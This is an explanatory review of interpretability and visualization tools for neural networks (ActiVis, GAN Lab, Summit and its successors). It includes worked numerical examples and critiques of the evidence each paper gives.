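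ActiVis uses a sample too, but only for the prediction panel, which shows about 1,000 inputs by default and lets users add their own test cases. The group averages cover the full dataset, and computing them takes about as long as testing the model. Kahng and colleagues tried ActiVis on a dataset with 5 million training examples and write that it can handle billions. At that size, the panel could easily miss a rare kind of error. If one input in 10,000 has the error, a billion inputs would include 100,000 examples of it, but about 90% of random samples of 1,000 would contain none.

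Adding a new group is slow because ActiVis has to reload the dataset and check every input against the condition. Kahng and colleagues consider this acceptable because users often already have groups in mind. But a user who notices something odd and wants to split a group in two has to wait, so the design works best for testing hypotheses users already have. An engineer suggested that ActiVis should identify interesting groups automatically, such as phrases whose activations differ sharply from those of a class, but the team left this for future work.

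### Questions that begin with "What is"

Kahng and colleagues demonstrate ActiVis with an invented user, Susan, who trains a convolutional network to sort questions into six categories, including locations, numbers and descriptions. Her data come from TREC, a public collection of 5,500 labeled questions.

Susan opens the last hidden layer. Each row shows the average activations for one of the six classes, and the rows look clearly different from one another, which seems promising. But the t-SNE map, which plots each question separately, shows overlap between classes that the averages hid. This overlap suggests that the network gets some questions wrong.

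In the prediction panel, she sees that many questions about numbers are misclassified. She adds two correctly classified number questions and two misclassified ones to the matrix and finds that their activations are very different. This was almost bound to happen because the output layer computes its answer from these activations, so questions that get different answers must have different activations.

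Many of the misclassified questions have square borders in the color for descriptions. She reads these questions and notices that they often begin with "What is". Questions about descriptions typically begin this way, but "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" asks for a number. She creates a group for "What is" and sees no pattern in its row. She concludes that the network may not have learned to distinguish the different meanings of "What is", and decides to train new models with other settings, such as longer n-grams (runs of consecutive words), so that the network can process more of the question at once.

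The conclusion is plausible, but the row for "What is" is poor evidence for it. The row averages number and description questions, so a network that separated them perfectly could still produce a row with no visible pattern, as neurons 1 and 2 did above. Susan could have checked by creating one group for "What is" questions about numbers and another for those about descriptions. She found the phrase by reading the errors, which she could have done with a plain list of wrong answers. The story ends before she retrains the network, so it doesn't show whether longer n-grams help.

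### Three sessions with Facebook staff

Kahng and colleagues tested ActiVis with three people at Facebook who worked on text classification, whom they called Bob, Dave and Carol. Each had a 60-minute session and used their own models and data while thinking aloud. Questions about their usual work took up the first 20 minutes, which left at most 40 minutes with the tool.

Bob, a software engineer with expertise in language processing, wanted to detect what people intend when they write something like "I need a ride". He started with the graph because his model relied on convolutions and he was curious about how they worked. He found where the model used padding, the filler values added to an input. He then opened the convolution layer's output and saw that some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter produced little response. Kahng and colleagues write that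 this helped him identify words that might be more useful for classification.

Bob probably made this discovery without using group averages. The output of a convolution over text has a row for each position in the text, so its size depends on the text's length, and there is no obvious way to average the outputs for a five-word text and a fifty-word text. For layers like this, ActiVis shows only single inputs. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) write in a short workshop summary, *Designing a Visual Analytics System for Industry-Scale Deep Neural Network Models*, that ActiVis supports as many kinds of data and model as FBLearner does. That is true only in a weak sense if ActiVis can't compare groups, its main feature, for some layers.

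Dave, a newer engineer, also worked on detecting intentions but was more interested in preparing training data. Like Bob, he had his own test cases and liked comparing them with other examples from the positive and negative classes. The paper doesn't mention anything he learned about his model.

Carol, a data scientist, added many texts to the matrix and noticed that some had surprisingly similar activations despite seemingly very different content. Whether this is a fault depends on the texts' labels, which Kahng and colleagues don't give. A classifier should produce similar activations for unrelated texts of the same class, at least in its later layers.

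Carol also saw that some neurons were not active at all. The texts she had picked might not have triggered them. A group average over the whole dataset can show whether this is the reason. ReLU activations are never negative, so an average of zero means that the neuron was inactive on every input. She guessed that different training settings would improve the model and decided to change them.

The expert who found silent neurons with CNNVis went on to repair his network, but Kahng and colleagues don't report what happened to Carol's model. In their sessions, three people quickly learned to navigate ActiVis and two of them noticed things they hadn't expected, but the sessions don't show that anyone ended up with a better model. Subramonyam and Hullman found that such small groups of experts are common in VIS4ML.

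### The ranking-model scenario and later use

The paper includes a hypothetical scenario that Kahng and colleagues wrote after asking researchers and engineers on other teams how they might use ActiVis. Alice, a research scientist, trains a network to recommend content using billions of examples with thousands of numerical features. The output layer responds similarly to positive and negative examples, and many neurons have activations close to zero. She then trains new versions with different settings, including fewer neurons, and some of them perform better.

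Alice then defines groups from 50 features already known to be important and finds a neuron that responds strongly to only one group. Kahng and colleagues suggest that such a neuron may be useful for prediction. However, if each feature gave four groups and the layer had 100 neurons, the matrix would have 20,000 cells, and a few would probably stand out by chance, especially for small groups.

Like CNNVis and LSTMVis, ActiVis cannot switch off a neuron to test whether the network relies on it. Kahng and colleagues propose displaying gradients instead of activations, which they say would be straightforward. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron measures how much the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Gradients would come closer to showing what the network uses, although removing a neuron can have a very different effect from changing its activation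 slightly.

Kahng and colleagues also planned a long-term study of ActiVis at Facebook, which could have shown whether people kept using the tool and whether their models improved. If they carried it out, they don't seem to have published the results.

Later references to ActiVis include little information about its use. Chau, one of the paper's co-authors, describes it on his university home page as "deployed on Meta's ML platform used by 25% engineers". Facebook gave the same percentage for FBLearner Flow as a whole in May 2016, a month after work on ActiVis began, so the figure seems to count people who used the platform. How many of them ever opened ActiVis is unknown.

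## How GAN Lab shows a small generative model during training

*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) is a web page that trains a small generative model in the visitor's browser and draws the model's parts as they change. Minsuk Kahng, who was also lead author on the ActiVis paper, built it with colleagues at Georgia Tech and Google. ActiVis was designed for engineers examining their own models, while GAN Lab is for learners, who can watch a model train from scratch and change its settings along the way. Google's TensorFlow Playground already offered this for simple classifiers, and Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg worked on both tools.

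### The two networks in a GAN

A generative model does roughly the reverse of a classifier, turning a few random numbers into something complicated, such as a picture of a face. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to train one by pairing it with a second network, and the pair is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

The first network, the generator $G$, takes random numbers $z$ (the "noise") and outputs a fake sample $G(z)$. The second network, the discriminator $D$, takes a real or fake sample and outputs its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the sample is real. For one real sample $x$ and one fake, the discriminator's loss is

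$$L_D = -\log D(x) - \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

This is low when the real sample scores close to 1 and the fake close to 0. In the original theory, the generator's loss is

$$L_G = \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

which falls as the fake's score rises. The same term appears in both losses with opposite signs, so any change to the fakes that lowers one loss raises the other.

Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them. $L_G$ is then almost flat, so the generator gets little information about how to improve. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) explains that training works better in practice if the generator minimizes $-\log D(G(z))$ instead. This loss also falls as the fake's score rises, but for a fake with a score of 0.01 its gradient is 99 times as strong.

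If training succeeds, the fake samples match the real ones, and the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Its loss is then about 1.39, and the generator's loss, in the form used in practice, is about 0.69. Since neither loss should approach zero, a falling loss curve is weaker evidence of progress than it would be for a classifier.

### Why training can oscillate or collapse

The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores, so it gets no direct information about where the real samples are. These scores go out of date whenever the generated samples move.

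A toy model shows how this can cause oscillation. Put all the real samples at 0 on a line and all the fakes at position $g$. Let $s$ be the slope of the discriminator's scores, so that a negative $s$ moves the fakes left. A fully trained discriminator would have $s = -g$, but each round of training takes it only a fraction $a$ of the way there. The generator then moves the fakes by $b$ times the slope:

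$$s \leftarrow s + a(-g - s)$$

$$g \leftarrow g + b\,s$$

With $g = 4$, $s = 0$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the fakes move to 2, then 0, then −1. They are in the right place after two rounds, but the discriminator hasn't fully adjusted, so the old slope carries them past it. They stay at −1 for a round and then return through −0.5 and 0 to 0.25. Halving $a$, the discriminator's speed, increases the first overshoot from 1 to about 1.7. Cutting $b$, the generator's speed, to a quarter instead reduces the overshoot to 0.04.

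The other common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few different outputs, or just one. The generator's loss scores each fake separately and has no term for variety. If the real samples form three clusters, the generator can get a good score by putting every fake in the cluster the discriminator currently rates highest. The discriminator may then learn to reject samples there, and the generator may move all its fakes to another cluster. This explains why collapse is possible, but Kahng and colleagues noted in 2018 that its exact cause was still an open research question.

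### Dots, a colored field and a warped grid

In GAN Lab, each sample is a point in the plane, given by two numbers. The user picks a distribution of real samples, such as a line or a ring, or draws a new one with a brush.

A diagram on the left shows the generator, the discriminator and the data that pass between them. On a large canvas next to it, the visitor can overlay any of six layers in the same coordinates. Real samples appear as green dots and fakes as purple. Kahng and colleagues avoided the usual pairing of green with red because they didn't want to suggest that fake data are bad.

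GAN Lab shows the discriminator as a grid of colored cells behind the dots. Each cell's color shows the score the discriminator would give a sample there, green for likely real and purple for likely fake. As the scores approach 0.5, the grid turns gray.

The generator is harder to draw because it is a rule for moving points. GAN Lab lays a regular square grid over the noise and draws the grid after the generator has moved it, with some squares stretched and others squeezed. A squeezed square holds the same share of the noise in a smaller area, so GAN Lab makes it more opaque. With a very fine grid, the picture would look almost the same as the cloud of fake points.

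Pink lines show the generator's gradients. Each line starts at a fake sample and points in the direction that would lower the generator's loss. Longer lines show stronger gradients.

A third panel plots both losses and two measures of the distance between the real and fake distributions over time. GAN Lab divides the plane into cells and compares the share of real and fake samples in each. One measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. If the real samples fill three cells equally and all the fakes are in one of them, it is about 0.32, so it can be used to detect a collapse even when every fake looks real.

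### One training step

Each round of training updates the discriminator and then the generator. A slow-motion mode divides each update into five steps, and highlights the parts of the diagram involved. Take an invented real sample at (0.3, 0.8) and a fake at (0.6, 0.3), and suppose that the generator gets the same noise both times:

| Step | Updating the discriminator | Updating the generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
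| 1. Run the generator | The noise becomes a purple dot at (0.6, 0.3) | The same dot appears |
| 2. Run the discriminator | The real sample scores 0.6 and the fake 0.7 | The fake now scores 0.5 |
| 3. Compute the loss | −log 0.6 − log 0.3 = 1.71 | −log 0.5 = 0.69 |
| 4. Compute gradients | GAN Lab finds how each of the discriminator's weights affects the loss | A pink line points from the fake towards the greener area at the upper left |
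| 5. Update the weights | The scores become 0.7 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 1.05 | The fake moves to (0.55, 0.4) and scores 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60 |

The first update changes the colors behind the dots without moving the dots, and the area around the fake dots fades from green to gray. The second update moves the fake dots and bends the grid, while the colors stay the same.

Each pink line shows where a fake sample would move if it could move independently of the others. But all the fake samples depend on the same generator weights, so an update moves them together, and a sample may not follow its line exactly.

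### Changing the training while it runs

Kahng and colleagues illustrate the use of GAN Lab with two invented users. One is Alice, a data scientist new to GANs, who uses buttons that update only one of the two networks. When she updates the generator several times in a row, the fake samples move towards the real ones and then past them. She notices that they were moving towards the green area of the field, which happened to lie in the same direction as the real samples. She then updates only the discriminator, and the green area shifts back to the real samples. When she alternates the two, the fake samples settle in the right place.

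In this small controlled experiment, Alice can find out in a few clicks what happens if the discriminator stops learning. A static diagram with an arrow from discriminator to generator doesn't show this.

Bob, a machine learning engineer, sees the fake samples oscillate around the real ones. He lowers the discriminator's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates, and the oscillation gets worse. He restores it and lowers the generator's rate, and the oscillation subsides. The toy model gives the same result for the same changes. Bob then chooses a distribution with three clusters and adds layers to both networks. All the fake samples seem to vanish because they have collapsed into a single point hidden under the real ones. He tries other settings and finds that collapse is more common in larger networks.

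Experts already had visual tools for GANs. Kahng and colleagues mention DGMTracker, which plots how quantities inside the model change over training, and GANViz, which uses t-SNE to compare real and fake images from a chosen point in training. Like CNNVis, these tools help specialists work out what happened in a model built for some other purpose. GAN Lab's model exists only for users to experiment with, so they can deliberately make it fail and see what happens.

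GAN Lab also shows less of the inside of a network than CNNVis or ActiVis. It draws each network as a box and shows what the whole network does to points in the plane, without displaying any hidden neurons. A user can learn that the generator depends on the discriminator, but not what each of the generator's layers does. To learn that, researchers need a method like *GAN Dissection*, which changes neuron activations in a trained image GAN to edit its pictures.

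### Two dimensions instead of images

The GAN in GAN Lab produces pairs of numbers rather than the realistic images that made GANs famous. Such a GAN has no practical use, according to the site's introduction, *Play with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) in your browser!*, but Kahng and colleagues chose it because they could plot each pair directly on a two-dimensional screen. They didn't need t-SNE or a similar method to reduce the dimensions, so the distances on the canvas are the real distances. Training is also fast enough to run in a browser.

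Using two-dimensional data also makes the colored field and the divergence measures possible. A grid with ten cells along each axis has 100 cells in two dimensions but a trillion in 12, and a 64-by-64-pixel color image has 12,288 dimensions. A tool for image GANs can show the discriminator's score for particular images, but not for every possible image at once.

A drawback of using two-dimensional data is that GAN Lab's users may learn things that don't hold in higher dimensions. Kahng and colleagues expect the general concepts to transfer, such as how data flow through the model and how the losses drive the updates. They leave open whether behavior such as mode collapse would be easy to reproduce with high-dimensional data. Image GANs do collapse, but Bob's finding that larger networks collapse more often might not apply to them.

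Another of Bob's lessons seems riskier. He updates the discriminator three times for each generator update, and training speeds up. Kahng and colleagues explain that a stronger discriminator gives the generator stronger gradients. That can be true when real and fake points overlap, as they easily do in a plane. With images, the discriminator has far more ways to tell real from fake, and if it becomes very confident, the generator gets almost no gradient from its original loss. A learner who took "train the discriminator more" as a general rule could therefore make an image GAN worse.

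### What users did with it

GAN Lab took 11 months of design and revision. An early version had a long list of settings and no diagram of the model. Pilot users, including machine learning experts, found it hard to use because they had to remember which setting belonged to which part. The team added the diagram and put each setting next to the part it controls. The warped grid also puzzled users, since it can be too distorted to recognize as a grid that was once square. The team added an animation from the square grid to the warped one, which Kahng and colleagues write that all users understood immediately.

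GAN Lab went online in September 2018. It runs entirely on the visitor's computer, so a large audience doesn't overload a server. More than 70,000 people from over 160 countries tried it in the first year, and the total passed 130,000 by July 2020. Kahng and Chau report these figures in *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?*, a follow-up presented at IEEE VIS in October 2020.

The 2018 paper has no user study beyond its account of the pilot users. The follow-up has a small one with six students, five of them PhD students who had taken a deep learning course. They got a five-minute overview of GANs and a five-minute tutorial, then explored the tool. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 6.5 for helping them understand what a GAN consists of and 5.5 for helping them understand the generator, the lowest of the 12 ratings. One student tried to reproduce mode collapse, which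 he had read about. Students who knew less about GANs were sometimes unsure what to try.

Kahng and Chau also analyzed 20 weeks of clicks from 6,828 visitors who clicked at least once. Only 1,239 of them, or 18%, clicked at least 25 times. Of these more active visitors, 88% trained a model on another of the ready-made distributions and 61% looked at the generator's grid, but only 26% used slow motion and only 22% trained one network with the other frozen, the experiment from which Alice learned the most.

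### Whether anyone learned about GANs

Neither paper measured learning. The six students rated their own understanding, and the overview they heard first may also have improved it. Clicks measure interest at best. Kahng and Chau say that a suitable test is hard to design. In older studies of algorithm animations, researchers could ask for the next state of a search tree after an insertion, but GAN training is complex and partly random. Some questions about it still have clear answers. For example, a tester could show a learner a colored field and some fake samples, and ask which way the samples will move if only the generator trains.

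Researchers have evaluated later tools for learners in larger studies, but these did not always measure learning. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) reports a study in which 31 graduate students tried seven tools for five to seven minutes each. GAN Lab scored 64.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, slightly below the usual average of 68, and the researchers' own tool, NeuroViz, scored highest at 81. The students already knew how neural networks work, and the study recorded their opinions without testing what they had learned. GAN Lab also covers a harder subject than NeuroViz, which shows a single ordinary network.

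*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Kahng and Chau co-wrote, provides better evidence. The tool runs GPT-2, a small language model, in the browser and lets people type in text and follow it through the network. In a study with 90 participants, non-experts who used it understood the material significantly better than those who had a blog post or a video. This supports interactive explanation in general, but Transformer Explainer includes step-by-step guidance, which the beginners in GAN Lab's study lacked, and it shows a model that has already been trained.

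## How Summit summarizes what an image classifier uses to recognize a class

Summit is a visual analytics system that draws one diagram for each class an image classifier can recognize. The diagram for "white wolf" shows the channels that respond most strongly to photos of white wolves and the links between them. These channels range from fur and ear detectors in early layers to face and body detectors in later ones. CNNVis also drew channels and their links, but its grids became hard to read beyond about 100 classes. In *Summit* (2019), Hohman, Park and colleagues produced diagrams for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labeled photos.

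The classifier is InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google whose top five predictions include the correct label for 89.5% of photos. Summit covers nine of its layers, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. Hohman and colleagues call each diagram an attribution graph. In 2025, researchers tracing circuits in language models used the same name for a graph they built differently.

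### Counting the most active channels

Summit first runs every photo through the network and reduces each channel's grid of activations to its maximum. For photo $n$ and channel $j$ in a given layer, where $Y_n[h,w,j]$ is the activation at row $h$ and column $w$, this is

$$Z_{nj} = \max_{h,w}\; Y_n[h,w,j]$$

Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum instead of the average because a clear dog's ear in one corner of a photo would barely affect the average.

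Summit then decides which channels count as strongly active on that photo. Taking a fixed number of them would work badly if one channel dominated, because the rest of the list would be filler, or if many channels were about equally active, because the cutoff would be arbitrary. So Summit computes each channel's share of the layer's total:

$$s_{nj} = \frac{Z_{nj}}{\sum_k Z_{nk}}$$

Summit starts with the channel that has the largest share and adds the next largest until their combined share reaches 3%. In a layer with 500 channels, the average share is 0.2%. If the strongest channels have about 1% each, Summit records around three of them.

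Finally, Summit counts the photos in class $c$ for which it recorded channel $j$, giving $A_{cj}$. Each photo adds at most 1 to a channel's count, so a few extreme inputs can't dominate the result as they could in ActiVis, which averaged activations over a group.

A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. It uses three photos of sheep and a layer with channels for wool, grass and sand. A 3% threshold makes no sense with three channels, so the example uses 50% and includes the channel that crosses it.

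| Photo | Wool | Grass | Sand | Recorded channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (pasture) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | grass |
| 2 (pasture) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | wool, grass |
| 3 (beach) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | wool, sand |

For the class "sheep", the counts are 2 for wool, 2 for grass and 1 for sand.

### Measuring the influence of one channel on another

These counts don't show how channels in different layers are related. For that, Summit uses the way a convolutional layer computes its output. Before the ReLU, each output channel $Y_j$ is a sum of contributions from the input channels $X_i$:

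$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

Here $K_i^{(j)}$ is the part of filter $j$ that applies to input channel $i$, and $*$ means sliding it across the channel's grid. Each term in the sum is itself a grid, showing how much channel $i$ adds to channel $j$ at every position. Summit reduces this grid to its maximum:

$$L_{ij} = \max_{h,w}\; \big(X_i * K_i^{(j)}\big)[h,w]$$

For each output channel and each photo, Summit records the five input channels with the largest $L_{ij}$. The weight of the link from $i$ to $j$, $I_{cij}$, is the number of photos in class $c$ for which Summit recorded that link. Hohman and colleagues used a fixed number of channels here because the influence values were less often concentrated in a few channels than the activations were.

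Some channels in InceptionV1 connect through an intermediate layer. Summit assigns each of these two-step paths the smaller of its two weights.

Suppose that the sheep example has a second layer, with channels for a sheep's body, pasture and beach, and these weights:

| Input | Sheep's body | Pasture | Beach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wool | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 2 | −1 |
| Sand | 0 | −2 | 1 |

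If each channel has only one position, sliding a filter across it is the same as multiplying by the weight. On photo 1, wool contributes 3.0 to the body channel and grass contributes 3.6, so the body channel's activation is 6.6. The pasture channel gets 12 from grass and −2 from sand, which makes 10. The beach channel gets 1 from sand and −6 from grass, and the ReLU turns the sum of −5 into zero. In this layer, the 50% rule records pasture on photo 1 and body on photos 2 and 3, so the counts are 2 for body, 1 for pasture and 0 for beach.

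With only three inputs, recording the top five would keep every link, so the example records only the strongest input for each output. The strongest input to the body channel is grass on photo 1 and wool on photos 2 and 3. On all three photos, the strongest input is grass for pasture and sand for beach. The links are therefore wool to body (weight 2), grass to body (weight 1), grass to pasture (weight 3), and sand to beach (weight 3).

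### Ranking channels with PageRank

The full graph for an ImageNet class typically has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links, which is far too many to display. To choose among them, Summit uses personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A page gets a high PageRank score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The personalized version also gives each node a fixed share of the score, set in advance:

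$$r_v = (1-d)\,p_v + d\sum_u r_u\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_{v'} w_{uv'}}$$

The score of channel $v$ is $r_v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the link from $u$ to $v$. The fixed share $p_v$ comes from the activation counts. Summit divides the counts in each layer by the layer's largest count, so that no layer starts with an advantage, and the algorithm then scales the results to add up to 1. The damping factor $d$ sets how much of the score comes from links. Hohman and colleagues don't give its value, but they used the NetworkX library, whose default in *pagerank_alg.py* is 0.85.

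Summit repeats this update 100 times. Then, in each layer, it selects channels from the highest score down until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score. Those channels and the links between them form the attribution graph.

With $d = 0.85$, the sheep example gives these scores. Since channels in the last layer have no outgoing links, their score returns to all channels in proportion to $p_v$.

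| Channel | Count | Count ÷ layer's largest | Score | Share of layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wool | 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 40% |
| Grass | 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 40% |
| Sand | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Sheep's body | 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 57% |
| Pasture | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 31% |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 12% |

A 60% cutoff keeps the channels for wool and grass in the lower layer and the channels for the sheep's body and pasture in the upper layer. The graph then shows the wool and grass channels feeding the body channel, and the grass channel also feeding the pasture channel.

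The example passes scores forward only, so feeding two important channels does not raise grass's score. Hohman and colleagues describe the graph as directed, but they also write that the first and last layers would tend to score low because each has only one neighboring layer. That explanation fits better with scores passing in both directions. If scores did pass both ways, grass would rank above wool, but the example would still keep the same four channels.

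Producing the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors. A single class takes a few minutes on one processor.

### Why inhibitory links tend to disappear

On photo 3, the sheep on the beach, the pasture channel gets 3 from grass and −8 from sand. Sand has the larger effect, since it turns the channel off. But Summit selects the largest signed value, so it records grass as the main influence even though the channel is inactive.

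This happens because the activations passed between layers come from ReLUs and are never negative. If every weight in $K_i^{(j)}$ is negative, every value in the contribution grid is zero or below, and the maximum will often be zero because the input channel is inactive somewhere in the photo. Any input with a positive contribution ranks higher, and with hundreds of inputs there are nearly always at least five of those. A filter with both positive and negative weights can still make the list if its contribution is positive at a single position, even if it mostly suppresses the output.

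Das, Park and colleagues (2020) kept the maximum in *Bluff*, a successor to Summit, and describe the effect as filtering out links that have little influence. That description seems wrong for links that suppress a channel. For example, in an account of research on InceptionV1's early layers, the newsletter Dynamically Typed describes a detector for black-and-white images that consists mostly of negative weights on color features. The detector works because color turns it off, and Summit's rule would omit most of the links responsible. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) propose studying such cases by finding images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, then separating the parts of each image that excite it from those that inhibit it.

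### The three views

Summit's main view shows the attribution graph for the selected class, with one row per layer and the output at the top. Each channel appears as a feature visualization, a synthetic image that an algorithm has adjusted to activate the channel as strongly as possible. Hohman and colleagues generated these images with the existing software library Lucid. A channel's size shows its count $A_{cj}$, and a link's thickness shows its weight $I_{cij}$. Synthetic images can be hard to interpret, so pointing at a channel also shows ten patches from real photos that activate it strongly.

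The number of channels in a row roughly indicates how the network represents a class. In mixed5a, "strawberry" has a few large channels, while "drum" has many smaller ones. The network therefore seems to have specific strawberry detectors by that layer.

A map in the corner shows each class as a dot. UMAP places classes with similar channel counts near each other, and users can switch between layers to watch the dots move. Below the map, a sidebar lists the classes in order of their similarity to the selected one, with the network's accuracy on each and a small histogram of its predicted probabilities. Users can sort the list by accuracy to find the classes that the network classifies least accurately.

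### Tench and the people holding them

InceptionV1 accurately recognizes the tench, a yellow-brown freshwater fish. When Hohman and colleagues explored the attribution graph for the tench class from the input upwards, they found no fish or water detectors in the early layers, but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appeared in mixed4d, a middle layer. These channels responded to the fish's body, but not to its eyes, face or fins. A later channel responded to hands holding fish.

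The team then looked at the training photos, most of which show a person holding a tench, presumably just after catching it. They concluded that the network represents the class by combining people detectors with detectors for brown fish bodies and scales.

The Summit paper tested this idea by looking at the graph for the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. The graph had no people detectors and few detectors for parts of a fish, but many for textures such as stripes and quills. These texture detectors fed a channel near the output that detects orange fish in water.

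The photos confirm that tench and people appear together in the training data, but not that the network needs the people to recognize tench. Finger detectors would rank highly for tench and be missing for lionfish even if they had no effect on the network's choice of label. The links show that people detectors feed the channel for hands holding fish, but the graph ends at mixed5b and leaves out the weights that turn that layer's channels into a score for "tench". The graph would look the same if the weight from the hands channel were close to zero.

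Hohman and colleagues nevertheless write that the prediction is "dependent on" this channel. They could have tested this by ablating the channel and checking whether the score for "tench" fell, but they don't report doing so.

Later experiments on other images give their account some support. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), researchers altered photos to make a classifier more confident that they showed a tench, and some of the results contained human fingers or even faces. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that a different method of altering photos also produced faces and hands. Unlike Summit, these experiments measure how an image affects the classifier's output, so they are better evidence that classifiers trained on ImageNet treat hands as a sign of tench, although they don't identify the channels responsible.

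But a classifier may not need to see hands to recognize a tench. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) followed up the Summit result by testing a classifier on photos of tench from Google Images. The classifier recognized all 40 tench that people were holding, 39 of 40 in a net, and 35 of 40 underwater. Because it did so well on tench in nets, the paper argues that "tench without people" is too broad a description of what the classifier gets wrong, and that the problem is tench underwater, though a gap of five photos is small. The result is compatible with the altered images, because hands could raise the score for "tench" even on photos where the fish alone would have been enough.

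### Horsecarts and bears

Some classes moved far on the map between layers. "Horsecart" started near machines such as harvesters and snowplows, moved close to bison, wild boar and oxen in the middle layers, and returned to the machines at the end. Its attribution graph contained features for people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, in later layers, horses' bodies with saddles and gear. It seems reasonable that a class combining an animal and a vehicle would have both kinds of neighbor.

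Each layer's map starts from the positions in the previous layer's map, so a large movement between them means more than it would between two independent UMAP layouts. Comparing the classes' channel counts directly would still be a safer way to check which classes are closest to each other.

Hohman and colleagues compared the attribution graphs for black bears and brown bears to see which channels they shared. The two classes shared many channels in mixed4c. Closer to the output, the graphs separated into detectors for black or brown fur and for black or brown bear faces, alongside some channels for bears in general. They concluded that InceptionV1 appears to tell the two classes apart by color, as a person might.

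This is plausible, but photos of black bears and brown bears differ in color, so color detectors would respond differently to them even if the classifier didn't use color to tell them apart. A simple test would have been to change only the fur color in a photo and see whether the label changes too. Hohman and colleagues present the bears as a single example and expect other pairs of classes to match human intuition less well.

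Summit also reports that the zebra and green mamba classes have only a few important channels in the middle layers. The paper suggests that a network could classify such photos early, without running its remaining layers, but it doesn't build one. It also mentions that the pattern might come from InceptionV1's training, which used extra classification outputs partway through the network.

### Five channels that respond to everything

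Some channels appeared in the graphs of unrelated classes. Channel 67 in mixed3a, for instance, responds to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues found five such channels, two in mixed3a and three in mixed3b, that were active regardless of the photo's content. They checked this by hand for more than 100 classes and by computer for every class. Their published code, *summit notebooks* (2020), includes an analysis of which channels the classes use most in each layer.

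They then recomputed every attribution graph without the five channels. This changed only the summary and was not an ablation, because the channels remained in the network and continued to affect its predictions.

The exclusion makes sense for a display meant to show what is characteristic of a class. But it also reveals a weakness in the counts, which measure how active a channel is, not how much it helps distinguish one class from another. A channel that responded to half of all photos would also rank highly in many graphs, and would be harder to notice than one that responded to all. Comparing each channel's count for a class with its count for the other classes would reduce the problem.

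Hohman and colleagues drew all their findings with Summit from their own exploration of one network. They showed the system to machine learning researchers at companies and government laboratories and discussed long-term studies in which those researchers would use it on their own models, but these studies were still plans at the time of the paper.

### Bluff and NeuroCartography

Two successors from the same group at Georgia Tech kept Summit's basic approach and changed what it summarizes. Bluff, by Das and colleagues, is for studying adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to an image so that a network mislabels it. It shows the channels that matter for the original class, the target class and the attacked images in one graph. Bluff ranks channels by their median activation instead of counting photos, because extreme values have little effect on a median. It also uses medians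 for the links, because the sets of images differ in size and counts could bias the comparison toward one of them. When attacks made InceptionV1 mistake diamondback snakes for vine snakes, a weak attack strongly activated 28 channels that were important to neither snake, and a strong one only 9. Das and colleagues found the same pattern for two other pairs of classes and concluded that weak attacks rely on many unrelated features. However, Bluff includes only images on which the attack succeeded, and those on which a weak attack succeeds may be unusual to begin with. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete a channel and see how the prediction changes, but the published version doesn't include this.

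Park, Das and colleagues (2021) built NeuroCartography to group channels in the same layer that detect the same thing. CNNVis grouped channels by their average activation on each class, which could put a wheel detector with a road detector. NeuroCartography first finds channels that share many of their 200 most activating photos, then checks whether they respond to the same area of the photo. Roads and cars often appear in the same photo but in different places, so the second check can separate their detectors. Park and colleagues tested the groups with 244 online workers, who saw image patches for six channels and picked out those that belonged together. The workers wrongly included an unrelated channel 11.8% of the time with NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% of the time with groups chosen by hand. When all six channels were random, they saw a nonexistent pattern 30.6% of the time.

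NeuroCartography also lets users activate a group directly. It sets every value in the group's activation grids to 1, without any input photo, and passes the result through the later layers. For example, activating a group for dog faces excited later channels for furry dog faces. This is an intervention, which Summit doesn't offer. But because the network processes nothing else at the time, the test shows only which later channels the group can excite, not what the group contributes when the network labels a real photo.

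Grouping channels also assumes that each channel has a single meaning. Park and colleagues mention a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. NeuroCartography can't split this channel into separate features.

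## How ConceptViz and later tools explore sparse autoencoder features

Mechanistic interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the meanings that a single unit can mix, but they then have to find the relevant features among many others. Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, for example, have 425,984 features across the model's layers. ConceptViz, which Li and colleagues presented at IEEE VIS in November 2025, helps people find the features that match a concept such as "plant" and check the match.

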